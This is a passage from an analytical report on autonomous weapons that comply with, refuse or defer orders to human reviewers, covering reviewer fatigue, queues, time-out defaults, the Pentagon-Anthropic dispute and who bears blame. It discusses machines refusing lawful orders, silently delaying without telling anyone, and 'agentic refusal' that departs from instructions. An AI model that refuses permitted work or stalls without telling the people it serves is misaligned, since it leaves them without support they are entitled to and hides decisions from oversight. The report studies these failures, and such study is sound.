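Partial compliance is harder to classify. A drone might refuse to fire on a group of people but send their position to an artillery unit, which could be as bad as firing. Gondil sorted replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and counted partial refusals as refusals. When he counted only full refusals, the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 percentage points. The team should split a compound order into separate actions and label each one lawful or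 unlawful. Sending the position is then a separate action, and counts as wrongful compliance if the attack would be unlawful.

A machine can also wait without telling anyone. Silent delay is not a deferral, because no reviewer knows there is a decision to make. The platoon may stay where it is, thinking support is on its way, when an explicit refusal would have sent it looking for cover. If the order was lawful and the moment for it passes, the team should record a wrongful refusal, whatever the order's status in the machine's log.

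## What reviewers and delay do to the value of deferral

Deferral lowers the total cost in the example from 1,197 to 823 if the reviewer is equally accurate all day and always answers in time. Real reviewers get tired, respond to warnings in ways that designers may not expect, and sometimes answer too late.

### The reviewer as a second detector

Factories, flight decks and power plants have long paired an automatic alarm with a human operator, who checks the data when the alarm sounds and decides what to do. In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods modelled the pair as two detectors whose errors partly coincide. Signal detection theory can describe such a pair because its measures apply to a human, a machine or both together (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, 2000).

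Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the alarm the best error rates on its own, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and its human monitor together. Suppose the machine in the example could only flag orders for the reviewer, who made every decision to refuse. At 1.80, the best threshold for the machine alone, it would flag 414 orders and the total cost would be 1,132. At 0.97, it would flag 1,739 orders and the total cost would fall to 897. The lower threshold is better because a false flag usually leads only to an unnecessary review, whereas an unlawful order that the machine doesn't flag gets no second check.

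That calculation assumes the reviewer's error rates stay the same, even though the lower threshold gives the reviewer four times as many orders to read. If the extra work raised the share of unlawful orders that the reviewer passes from 20% to more than about 34%, the threshold of 1.80 would be better. Sorkin and Woods found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator's strategy interacts with the alarm's threshold, and they recommend considering the operator's workload when setting the alarm.

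They also found that the machine and its reviewer together may be confined to a narrow range of error rates. In the flag-only design, an order is refused only if both detect it as unlawful, so a reviewer who approves 20% of unlawful orders limits correct refusals to 80%, even if the machine flags everything. A machine that can refuse the clearest cases itself is not bound by this limit, which is why the design with three outputs costs 823 instead of 897.

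### How reviewers respond to warnings

A reviewer should demand less evidence before blocking an order that the machine has flagged as suspicious. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which operators did shift their threshold towards an automated aid's verdict on each trial, but by less than the optimal amount, a pattern known as the "sluggish contingent cutoff".

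For example, suppose a reviewer's own evidence has a d′ of 2.5, with lawful orders averaging 0 and unlawful ones 2.5. The reviewer's best threshold is 1.89 if the machine rates an order 1% likely to be unlawful, and 0.75 if it rates the order 15% likely. With a threshold of 0.75, the reviewer would pass 4% of unlawful orders. A reviewer who lowered the threshold only halfway, from 1.89 to 1.32, would pass 12% of them.

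Reviewers, like the soldiers who use the machine, may stop taking it seriously if most of its warnings are false. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that users tend to disregard imperfect aids, even when the advice might help. In the example, only 54 of the 1,649 orders the machine defers are unlawful, about one in 30, so a reviewer who approved every order unread would be right 97% of the time. The total cost would then be 1,615, well above the 1,197 for the machine with no reviewer.

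False alarms also interfere with the reviewer's other tasks. In four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby air traffic, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms made people worse at a tracking task and a memory task. Lowering the alert threshold still hurt performance when the alerts indicated how likely a conflict was. Sending a probability with each deferred order may therefore help the reviewer judge the order without making the interruptions less disruptive.

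Fatigue also makes reviewers less reliable. In discussing armoured-vehicle crews, National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* observes that people are poorly suited to watching for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. In the example, the same 12-point fall, from blocking 80% of unlawful orders to 68%, would raise the total cost from 823 to 954.

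Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling detection rate can reflect either lower sensitivity or a changed threshold, and that common tests of vigilance produce too few false alarms to distinguish the two. An army needs to know which has happened, because a tired reviewer who can no longer read the video needs rest, while one who has come to expect lawful orders may only need a reminder that some are unlawful.

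### Two experiments with officer cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how future officers use advice from an AI. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, ten aircraft to classify as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After most first answers, a human analyst or an AI recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could then change theirs. Some cadets read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others that testing was still under way. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

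On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. These percentages understate how often bad advice misled people, because about half of the trials came with good advice. Counting only trials with bad advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

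They also report that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and call this algorithm aversion, a label that seems too strong. The 516 cadet trials appear to include every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so many of the "rejections" may come from cadets who were already right and had nothing to change.

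The cadets did pay attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't show it. The cadets had also done much better during practice, getting 77% correct, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing.

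An Australian team found even less reliance on AI. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition AI, which could be right or wrong. The labels had no effect on the 54 trainees who saw clear footage, so the team blurred the footage and tested another 27.

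The labels still had no statistically significant effect. Trainees made the correct decision in 77.6% of clear clips and 69.4% of blurred ones. What the stranger was holding mattered far more than any label. When the label was wrong and the stranger wore military clothing, most trainees shot a stranger who was holding an oddly shaped camera. In clear footage, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 32.1% with the camera and 93.7% with a rifle. In blurred footage, the figures were 19.6% and 87.3%.

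Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees hesitated to fire. They report that in clear footage 96.1% of decisions were correct when the right choice was to hold fire and 68.9% when it was to shoot. But hostile and harmless clips were about equally common, so the two rates should average about 77.6%, the overall figure, and instead they average 82.5%. The numbers fit much better if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right and 68.9% is the share of decisions to shoot that were right. On that reading the trainees fired too readily, which agrees with the camera results.

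The two experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, since both groups of cadets mostly trusted their own eyes. What differs is whether advice had any measurable influence, and there are several possible reasons:

- The Australians knew that the labels could be wrong, which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer as one explanation for the result. Many also said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Some of the Americans were told that their adviser was well tested.
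- The American experiment asked for a first answer, gave advice and then asked again, so it could detect each change of mind. The Australian one compared averages across clips, and its blurred round was small. Removing a wrong label from one set of blurred clips lowered the estimated chance of a correct decision from 87.3% to 69.6%, yet even this difference was not statistically significant.
- The Americans had seconds to answer, while some Australians said the clips dragged and gave them no sense of urgency.

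Neither experiment closely resembles a reviewer's job. Threats were common in both, whereas about one in 30 of the deferred orders in the example is unlawful. Participants could often see the answer for themselves, but a reviewer receives the orders that are hard for the machine to classify. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In the example, the machine carries out 15 unlawful orders without deferring them, and these would be errors of omission if a commander had relied on the machine to catch them.

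The Australian results suggest that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Trainees overwhelmingly felt they had made the right decision even when they hadn't, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

### Reviewer hours and queues

At five minutes per order, reviewing the 1,649 deferrals in the example would take about 137 hours, or 17 eight-hour shifts. This is a light workload if the deferrals are spread over a month. If all 10,000 orders arrive in one day, about 69 deferrals reach the reviewers every hour, and each reviewer can handle 12.

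Singh and colleagues give the condition for a team of reviewers to keep up:

(orders per hour × share deferred) / (number of reviewers × reviews per hour) < 1

Here the left side is 68.7/(12 × number of reviewers), so the army needs at least six on duty. Barely meeting the condition is not enough, because orders arrive at irregular intervals and some take longer to review than others. The table uses the standard queueing model that Singh and colleagues adopt, in which arrivals and review times vary randomly.

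| Reviewers on duty | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 5 | Grows all day; about 3.5 hours by the end |
| 6 | 16 minutes |
| 7 | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 40 seconds |

With five reviewers, the backlog grows by almost nine orders an hour and reaches about 209 after a day. By Little's law, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to human review of AI output, the expected wait is the backlog divided by the number of reviews per hour, here 209/60, or about 3.5 hours. *Flow-by-Flow* also warns that capping each reviewer's workload keeps reviews thorough but doesn't stop the backlog from growing. The system has to admit fewer cases to stop that growth.

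Orders also tend to come in bursts. If half of the day's orders arrived during a four-hour battle, the army would need 18 reviewers for those hours, when experienced officers are needed elsewhere.

A deferral band with fixed limits takes no account of reviewers or delay. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise social media platforms for using two fixed thresholds to choose which posts go to human reviewers, however long the queue is. In their alternative, the system defers a post only if the expected benefit of reviewing it outweighs the delay to other posts. Their simulations showed large gains over rules that ignored congestion.

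The loss from delay rises quickly as a queue lengthens. Saketos and colleagues calculate that the total loss from clearing a queue of b cases is proportional to b(b + 1), so it is nearly four times as large for 20 cases as for ten. Suppose the example has one reviewer, each review takes five minutes and every minute of waiting adds 0.01 to D, which starts at 0.1. With 13 orders ahead of a new one, D would be 0.75, which is above the 0.71 at which the band closes, so the machine should decide the new order itself. Counting the delay that each deferral causes for later orders, as Saketos and colleagues do, would close the band sooner.

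Narrowing the band is dangerous when the machine becomes less reliable, for instance in an unfamiliar theatre of war. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves that, in the paper's model, the best policy sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows and more as the machine's reliability falls. These adjustments conflict when the machine is unreliable and the reviewers are busy. Beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. An army in that position needs more reviewers, fewer orders or a better machine.

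Long queues can also make reviewers less careful. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), congestion raises the level of risk at which a reviewer checks a draft and shortens the remaining checks. The reviewer's error rates then depend on the length of the queue, so a team that measured them on a quiet day would overestimate the value of deferral in a battle.

### Orders that expire

Some orders lose their value when delayed. If the machine defers a lawful request for fire support and no one answers in time, the platoon goes without support, which is the same loss, R, that a refusal would cause. The deferral itself adds a loss of D. The total is R + D, which is at least R because D is never negative.

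If a share e of deferrals expire while the machine holds fire, the expected cost of deferring an order becomes

D + e(1 − q)R + (1 − e)[qmW + (1 − q)fR]

As before, q is the probability that the order is unlawful, m is the share of unlawful orders the reviewer passes, and f is the share of lawful orders the reviewer blocks. The formula has no term for unlawful orders that expire, because they do no harm. But 1,594 of the 1,649 deferred orders are lawful, so most of the orders that expire are worth carrying out. With the same band, deferral is no longer worthwhile once about 29% of deferred orders expire.

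If no reviewer answers, the machine could hold fire by default. It could also comply after a time-out, or do what it would have done without a reviewer, which is to comply if the probability of unlawfulness is below 4.8% and refuse if it is above. Similarly, Lykouris and Weng's system keeps a post up or takes it down according to its own estimate until a person can look at it.

The table shows the three defaults when a quarter of deferrals go unanswered. Lawful orders that expire count as wrongful refusals.

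| Default after a time-out | Wrongful compliances | Wrongful refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (all deferrals answered) | 26 | 139 | 823 |
| Hold fire | 23 | 518 | 1,147 |
| Comply | 37 | 119 | 1,021 |
| Decide at 4.8% | 30 | 193 | 958 |

Holding fire produces the fewest wrongful compliances and by far the most wrongful refusals, while complying does the opposite. For this set of deferred orders, holding fire is better than complying only if a wrongful compliance is more than about 29 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Deciding at the 4.8% threshold is better than either because it treats more suspicious orders differently from less suspicious ones. With that default, deferral remains worthwhile until about 69% of deferrals go unanswered.

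These figures assume that time-outs happen by chance, but people may cause them deliberately. If the machine complies when nobody answers, an officer can try to get an unlawful order past the reviewers by sending it when they are busiest. If it holds fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. Letting the machine decide at the 4.8% threshold limits both problems, since jamming would not stop the least suspicious orders and a busy hour would not let through the most suspicious. An army could also set the default by type of order, holding fire when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow and letting the machine decide when a platoon is under attack.

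Whatever the default, the machine should tell the person who gave the order that it has deferred and when it will stop waiting. A platoon that knows it will have an answer within two minutes can plan for both outcomes.

### Gathering more evidence while there is time

A machine that gathers more evidence while it waits for the reviewer needs a rule for when to stop looking. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide between two hypotheses when evidence arrives piece by piece. His sequential probability ratio test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations so far. It stops as soon as the product crosses an upper or a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. To keep the wrongful-refusal rate at about α and the wrongful-compliance rate at about β, the machine would

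- refuse when the product reaches (1 − β)/α
- comply when it falls to β/(1 − α)
- keep looking in between.

For α = 5% and β = 1%, the limits are 19.8 and about 1/95. When observations are independent and come from the same source, no other test with the same error rates uses fewer observations on average, because this one stops early in clear cases and takes more observations in doubtful ones.

The same idea works with the limits of the deferral band. Suppose a drone is ordered to fire on a group of people and rates the order 3% likely to be unlawful. It can circle once a minute to look for weapons. It would spot one on 60% of passes if the people were fighters and on 15% if they were villagers (invented figures). A sighting is therefore four times as likely if the order is lawful. A sighting on the first pass lowers the probability of unlawfulness to 0.8%, just below the band, so the drone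 complies without needing the reviewer. If it sees no weapon, the probability rises to 6% after one pass, 12% after two and 23% after three. That is above the upper limit of 17%, so the drone refuses, again without needing the reviewer.

Three passes over the same people may provide much less evidence than this calculation assumes, because errors can be correlated across passes. If the fighters have hidden their rifles under a tarpaulin, every pass will miss them.

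Wald's test also has no deadline. When there is one, the two limits should move closer together as time runs out, because another observation is less likely to arrive in time to be useful. If the reviewer can't be reached, the limits meet at R/(R + W), or 4.8%, at the deadline. This is the same rule as the best of the three defaults.

### A dispute over whom to call

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, argued over whether there would be time to consult anyone during an attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, questioned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about this in early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help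 stop them, because the company bans using its models with autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

Anthropic called this account "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence, and sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an explicit exception.

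A Washington Post report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), differs in some details. It describes an intercontinental ballistic missile and places the meeting in January. A defence official on the opposing side summarised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic denied this too. No recording or transcript has settled what Amodei said.

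If the Pentagon's account is right, Amodei was proposing a deferral with almost no chance of an answer in time. There would be only minutes or seconds to decide, e in the formula above would be close to 1, and R would include the deaths from a missile that got through. An order to intercept an incoming missile is also very likely to be lawful, so the machine should comply without asking anyone. If Anthropic's account is right, the company had reached the same conclusion, since an exception agreed in advance removes the need for a call.

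The two sides still disagreed about other uses. In *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026), officials said it was unworkable for the military to have to litigate individual uses with Anthropic, before or after the fact. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked its partner Palantir whether the operation had used Claude, an inquiry Anthropic has described as routine. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael later described a broader fear that "some refusal" might happen in the next fight and leave American forces at risk.

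The Pentagon's objection to phoning Anthropic, its supplier, is weak evidence that it would object to human review in general. Anthropic could have said whether its contract allowed a particular use, but it would have had no authority over the operation and probably little information about the target. A reviewer in the chain of command could have both authority and information, and could be on duty before the attack began. In the same weeks, a senior defence official told The Washington Post that the department still required a human in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons.

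## Who answers for a refused or deferred order

An army can hold a reviewer accountable for approving or blocking an order, but the reviewer rarely determines the outcome alone. A commander gave the order, an operator controlled the machine, and someone chose the costs that set its thresholds. How much each of them decided depends on whether the machine complied, refused or deferred.

### One order, three outputs

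Suppose a lieutenant orders a drone to fire on people running towards a bunker, and the drone defers to a reviewer any order it rates 0.9% to 17% likely to be unlawful. If it rates this order 0.5% likely to be unlawful, it fires without review. Whoever approved the lower limit had already decided that such orders need no review, and with that limit the machine in the report's example carries out 15 of the 100 unlawful orders unreviewed. The lieutenant still answers for the order, because the machine's compliance is no more an excuse than a superior's order is for a soldier who commits an obvious crime.

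If the drone rates the order at 30%, it refuses, because the upper limit is 17%. Nobody on the battlefield chose that result. The lieutenant wanted to fire, the operator passed the order on, and the reviewer never heard of it. The limit comes from W, R and the other figures, which someone may have chosen months earlier, knowing nothing about this platoon. If the people were fighters and soldiers die for lack of support, whoever chose those figures has the most to explain.

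At 6%, the drone defers. The reviewer then decides, using the evidence the drone sends and whatever time is left. If the reviewer approves, two people have chosen the attack. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the default applies, and whoever selected it has in effect decided. The operator can influence all three outcomes by moving the drone to a better viewpoint or rewording the order.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who delegates execution does not delegate responsibility. Filler's model is the US Navy captain, who answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep. As machines leave people less time to react, Filler expects responsibility to move "upstream", into the rules and limits that commanders authorise beforehand. That fits the refusal at 30% well, but a captain commands the whole ship, whereas headquarters may set a drone's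 thresholds and a lieutenant may give its orders. An army would have to state in advance what each of them is responsible for.

### How blame moves without control

Deferral puts a person's name on a decision, even if that person had little power over it. In the example, the machine working alone carries out 42 unlawful orders. With the reviewer who approves every deferred order unread, it carries out about 70, and an inquiry would find the reviewer's signature on 54 of them, although the reviewer added no judgement.

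*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage overlooked the designers who left out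 the indicator and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

In a similar case, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in 2018. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. The paper warns that "human-in-the-loop" arrangements can shift liability to users while the companies that supply the systems disclaim responsibility for the harm.

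A reviewer of deferred orders is especially exposed to blame, because the machine decides the easy orders itself and defers the hard ones. In the example, the fallible reviewer wrongly approves 11 of 1,649 deferred orders, or about one in 150. The machine wrongly carries out 15 of the 8,351 orders it handles without review, or about one in 550. The difference comes largely from how the designers divided the work, but someone comparing the rates might conclude that the reviewer was less reliable than the machine.

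Experiments suggest that the public would also tend to blame the person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had about 1,800 people consider mistakes by a two-member team at a bank, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Participants gave the human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that employee. The effect was explained by their seeing the AI as less autonomous. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the human more than the AI both when the human told the AI to hack bank accounts and when the AI told the human to do it.

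These findings concern imagined crimes and banking errors. They also don't show how people would divide blame among a reviewer, a lieutenant and the officer who approved the thresholds, all of whom are human.

### Measuring the reviewer's share

To say that a reviewer had blame without control, one needs some measure of control. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed one. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to someone, from causal responsibility, that person's actual contribution to the outcome. They measure the causal kind by

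Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the order's final outcome and Y is the machine's output. H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when an outcome is certain and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. For an outcome with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. The ratio is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty that the machine's output leaves unresolved, and the model assigns that fraction to the human.

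Suppose the machine recommends blocking 100 deferred orders and carrying out another 100, and the reviewer follows 98 recommendations of each kind. Half the orders are blocked, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The recommendation predicts the result correctly 98% of the time, so knowing it leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty. The reviewer's share is therefore 14%, although the reviewer formally decided all 200 orders.

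| Recommendations the reviewer follows | Reviewer's causal share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |

In the last row, a reviewer who tosses a coin gets the maximum share because the machine has no influence on the coin. The formula measures only influence, so an army still needs the reviewer's error rates to know whether that influence improves decisions. A low share doesn't prove negligence, because a reviewer who examines every order carefully and nearly always reaches the same conclusion as the machine gets the same 14% as one who copies it.

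The formula also applies to the whole system, with "comply", "refuse" and "defer" as the machine's three outputs. In the example of 10,000 orders, the fallible reviewer sees 16% and blocks about 123 of them, so the reviewer's share is about 42%. The reviewer who approves everything has a share of zero, because the machine's output then determines every outcome.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets and a human who makes the final decision to engage. They used signal detection theory and assumed that the human perfectly combines the machine's evidence with their own. When the machine's d′ was more than twice the human's, the human's causal share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. On those assumptions, a reviewer whose d′ dropped from 2.5 to below 1 through exhaustion would contribute little beside the machine in the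 example, whose d′ is 2. The reviewer's share also falls if engineers improve only the machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading, because they assign the human a role without ensuring any causal share.

In laboratory tests, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) found that the model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual share of responsibility and with the share they felt they had. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine to help them. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. A reviewer who overrules a good machine to feel useful would likewise have a larger causal share in the outcome but make worse decisions.

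### The case against refusal

In Douer and Meyer's model, the human loses influence as the machine improves. *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay by Arthur Holland Michel for the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, describes a related loss of influence when the machine refuses. Holland Michel discusses "agentic refusal", in which a system rejects or departs from an instruction so that it stays aligned with a higher goal. He grants that the idea looks harmless. Many people think weapons that can refuse would make armies comply more strictly with the law, and Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order.

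The argument against this view is that a person complies with the law only by deliberately following it when they could have broken it. When a machine refuses an unlawful order, it prevents a violation, but the commander has neither chosen to obey the law nor broken it. Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing". The more explicitly designers aim a machine's refusals at legal rules, the more the commander loses the agency that compliance requires. Holland Michel takes the standards for lawful use of autonomous weapons to require human agency, so this loss makes them harder to meet.

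Suppose one lieutenant checks that the people near a bunker are armed before ordering a drone to attack. Another doesn't look, and relies on the drone to refuse the order if something is wrong. With a perfect drone, neither would carry out an unlawful attack, and their records would be identical, although only the first tried to follow the law. The machine in the example, working alone, carries out 42 of every 100 unlawful orders, so their records would soon differ. The objection is therefore strongest against the machines that protect civilians best.

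One reply is that commanders already work under safeguards, such as coded locks on nuclear weapons and legal review of targets. Holland Michel anticipates part of this, noting that people who call for failsafes and self-destruct features have endorsed a kind of refusal, perhaps without realising it. But the reply needs better examples, because a lock makes no legal judgement and a lawyer who makes one normally just advises the commander, who still decides.

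A closer precedent is the soldier who refuses an unlawful order. That refusal also stops the commander from carrying out an intention, and the law demands it when the order is manifestly criminal. Few people would say that it wrongs the commander or damages the law, so the problem with machine refusal can't only be that it interrupts a commander's intention. But an inquiry can question a soldier, and soldiers refuse too rarely for a commander to plan on it. A commander who expects a machine to catch every mistake has less reason to look for mistakes. Filler, citing the philosopher Shannon Vallor, describes moral judgement as a capacity that depends on practice and may weaken when checklists and prompts replace it. The concern that commanders will exercise less judgement seems the most persuasive form of Holland Michel's worry, and an army could test it by measuring whether commanders issue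 more unlawful orders after they receive machines that refuse.

Another reply is that refusal adds protection. Grimal and Pollard would make it part of the duty to take precautions, and the villagers running for the bunker gain as much from a machine's refusal as from a lieutenant's good conscience. Holland Michel can accept this, having argued that prevention and compliance are different. But the law of war exists largely to protect people like the villagers, which is a strong reason to put prevention first if the two conflict. Heller (2023) adds that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare them with an idealised human who perceives accurately and understands rationally. The commander who loses some agency to a refusing machine may be more like Lieutenant Calley than like that ideal.

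A commander might also exercise agency by choosing the machine. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. An officer who knows what a drone will refuse, and takes it on patrol for that reason, has decided in advance to obey the law even when angry. This argument is weaker for a lieutenant whose headquarters imposed the drone, because the drone then mostly extends headquarters' will.

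*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when a machine removes some of their options. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or only one of six possible actions, though they could also reject every action it offered. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but having two options instead of six made no significant difference. A lieutenant whose drone refuses to fire can usually still call for artillery, wait or withdraw, and so might still feel responsible. But feeling responsible is not the same as having the agency Holland Michel describes, and no one in the experiment was trying to do anything unlawful.

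### A cost or a constraint

If deferral can put blame on someone who had no real control, a designer has to decide where to count that harm. One position is that it belongs in D, the cost of deferral, along with the reviewer's time and the delay. Reviewers who are unfairly blamed may face prosecution or lasting guilt, and leaving that harm out of the calculation gives it a value of zero.

Concerns about responsibility can justify either raising or lowering D, but neither change gives reviewers better evidence or more time. Suppose the army adds 0.2 to D because reviewers may become scapegoats. D rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the band narrows, and the machine defers 750 orders instead of 1,649. Fewer reviewers take unfair blame, but the machine decides about 900 more orders with no human involved. If the army values human judgement for its own sake and subtracts 0.1 from the original D instead, D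 falls to zero and the machine defers 3,380 orders. Reviewers then have twice as much work as they did originally and probably give each order less thought.

The other position treats responsibility as a separate constraint. An order counts as reviewed only if the reviewer had enough evidence, time and authority to decide it, and no gain elsewhere can make up for a lack of any of these. Some policy already takes this form. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the US requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at UN talks in March 2026 wanted binding language on human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life.

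*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a more exact proposal. It asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for operational commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. This would prevent approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request. But the example assumed five minutes per review, so a reviewer could meet the rule without knowing what was in the video.

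Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, give a deeper reason for a constraint. They argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do, because people can do more than the law strictly requires. A reviewer might block a lawful attack on exhausted, retreating soldiers out of mercy. That counts here as a wrongful refusal and raises the reviewer's error rate, but if the reviewer was right, the calculation treats a benefit as a cost.

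If the army ruled that only a human may refuse an order, the machine in the example would defer the 90 orders it now refuses outright, and the total cost would rise from 823 to 897. The reviewer would approve about 57 lawful orders that the machine would have wrongly refused, but would also let through six more unlawful ones. An army might accept the additional unlawful attacks so that a person answers for every refusal. Filler similarly argues that a commander who abstains from AI altogether, when it would spare civilians, bears some responsibility for the harm that follows.

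The minimum conditions for a real decision seem to fit better in the constraint than in D. If they aren't met, the reviewer isn't really deciding, and m and f, the reviewer's error rates in the deferral formula, don't describe real decisions. Once an army has met those conditions, the remaining burden on reviewers can be included in D like any other burden.

### What a record of deferral must hold

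Whatever its position, an army can apply it to a particular case only if it knows what the reviewer faced. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for a single past event. The first compares the probabilities the person should have reached from all the evidence with those supported by the machine's information alone or by the person's own information alone. If the machine's information alone supports the same probabilities as all the evidence, the person's share of the analysis is zero.

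The second measure scores how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew. It divides e raised to the expected value of the chosen action by e raised to the expected value of the best one. Suppose the evidence available to a reviewer made an order 10% likely to be unlawful, with W = 20 and R = 1. Approving it has an expected loss of 2 and blocking it a loss of 0.9, so an approval scores e^(−2)/e^(−0.9), or about 0.33. At 3%, approving is the better choice and scores 1, even if the people later turn out to have been villagers. The exact score depends on the units, since doubling both W and R would lower 0.33 to 0.11, but the ranking of the two actions stays the same.

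Neither calculation is possible if the log contains only the word "approved", a name and a time. The record of each deferral should contain five things.

| Entry | What an inquiry can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The evidence shown | Whether the reviewer could have seen that the order was unlawful, and whether the machine held relevant facts that it did not display |
| The probability | How strongly the machine warned the reviewer |
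| The threshold in force | Why the machine deferred the order, which costs and time-out default applied, and who approved them |
| The time available | Whether the reviewer could have examined the evidence before the order expired |
| The reviewer's reasons | Which facts the reviewer relied on, and whether they added anything to the machine's assessment |

Suppose the drone defers the bunker order at 6%, the reviewer approves it, and the people turn out to have been villagers. If the record shows four clear minutes of video with no weapon in sight, the reviewer has much to explain. If it shows one blurred frame and 20 seconds left to decide, the inquiry should examine whoever staffed the shift and set the time-out. If the machine had received a report of villagers sheltering nearby and never displayed it, the fault resembles the missing indicator at Three Mile Island.

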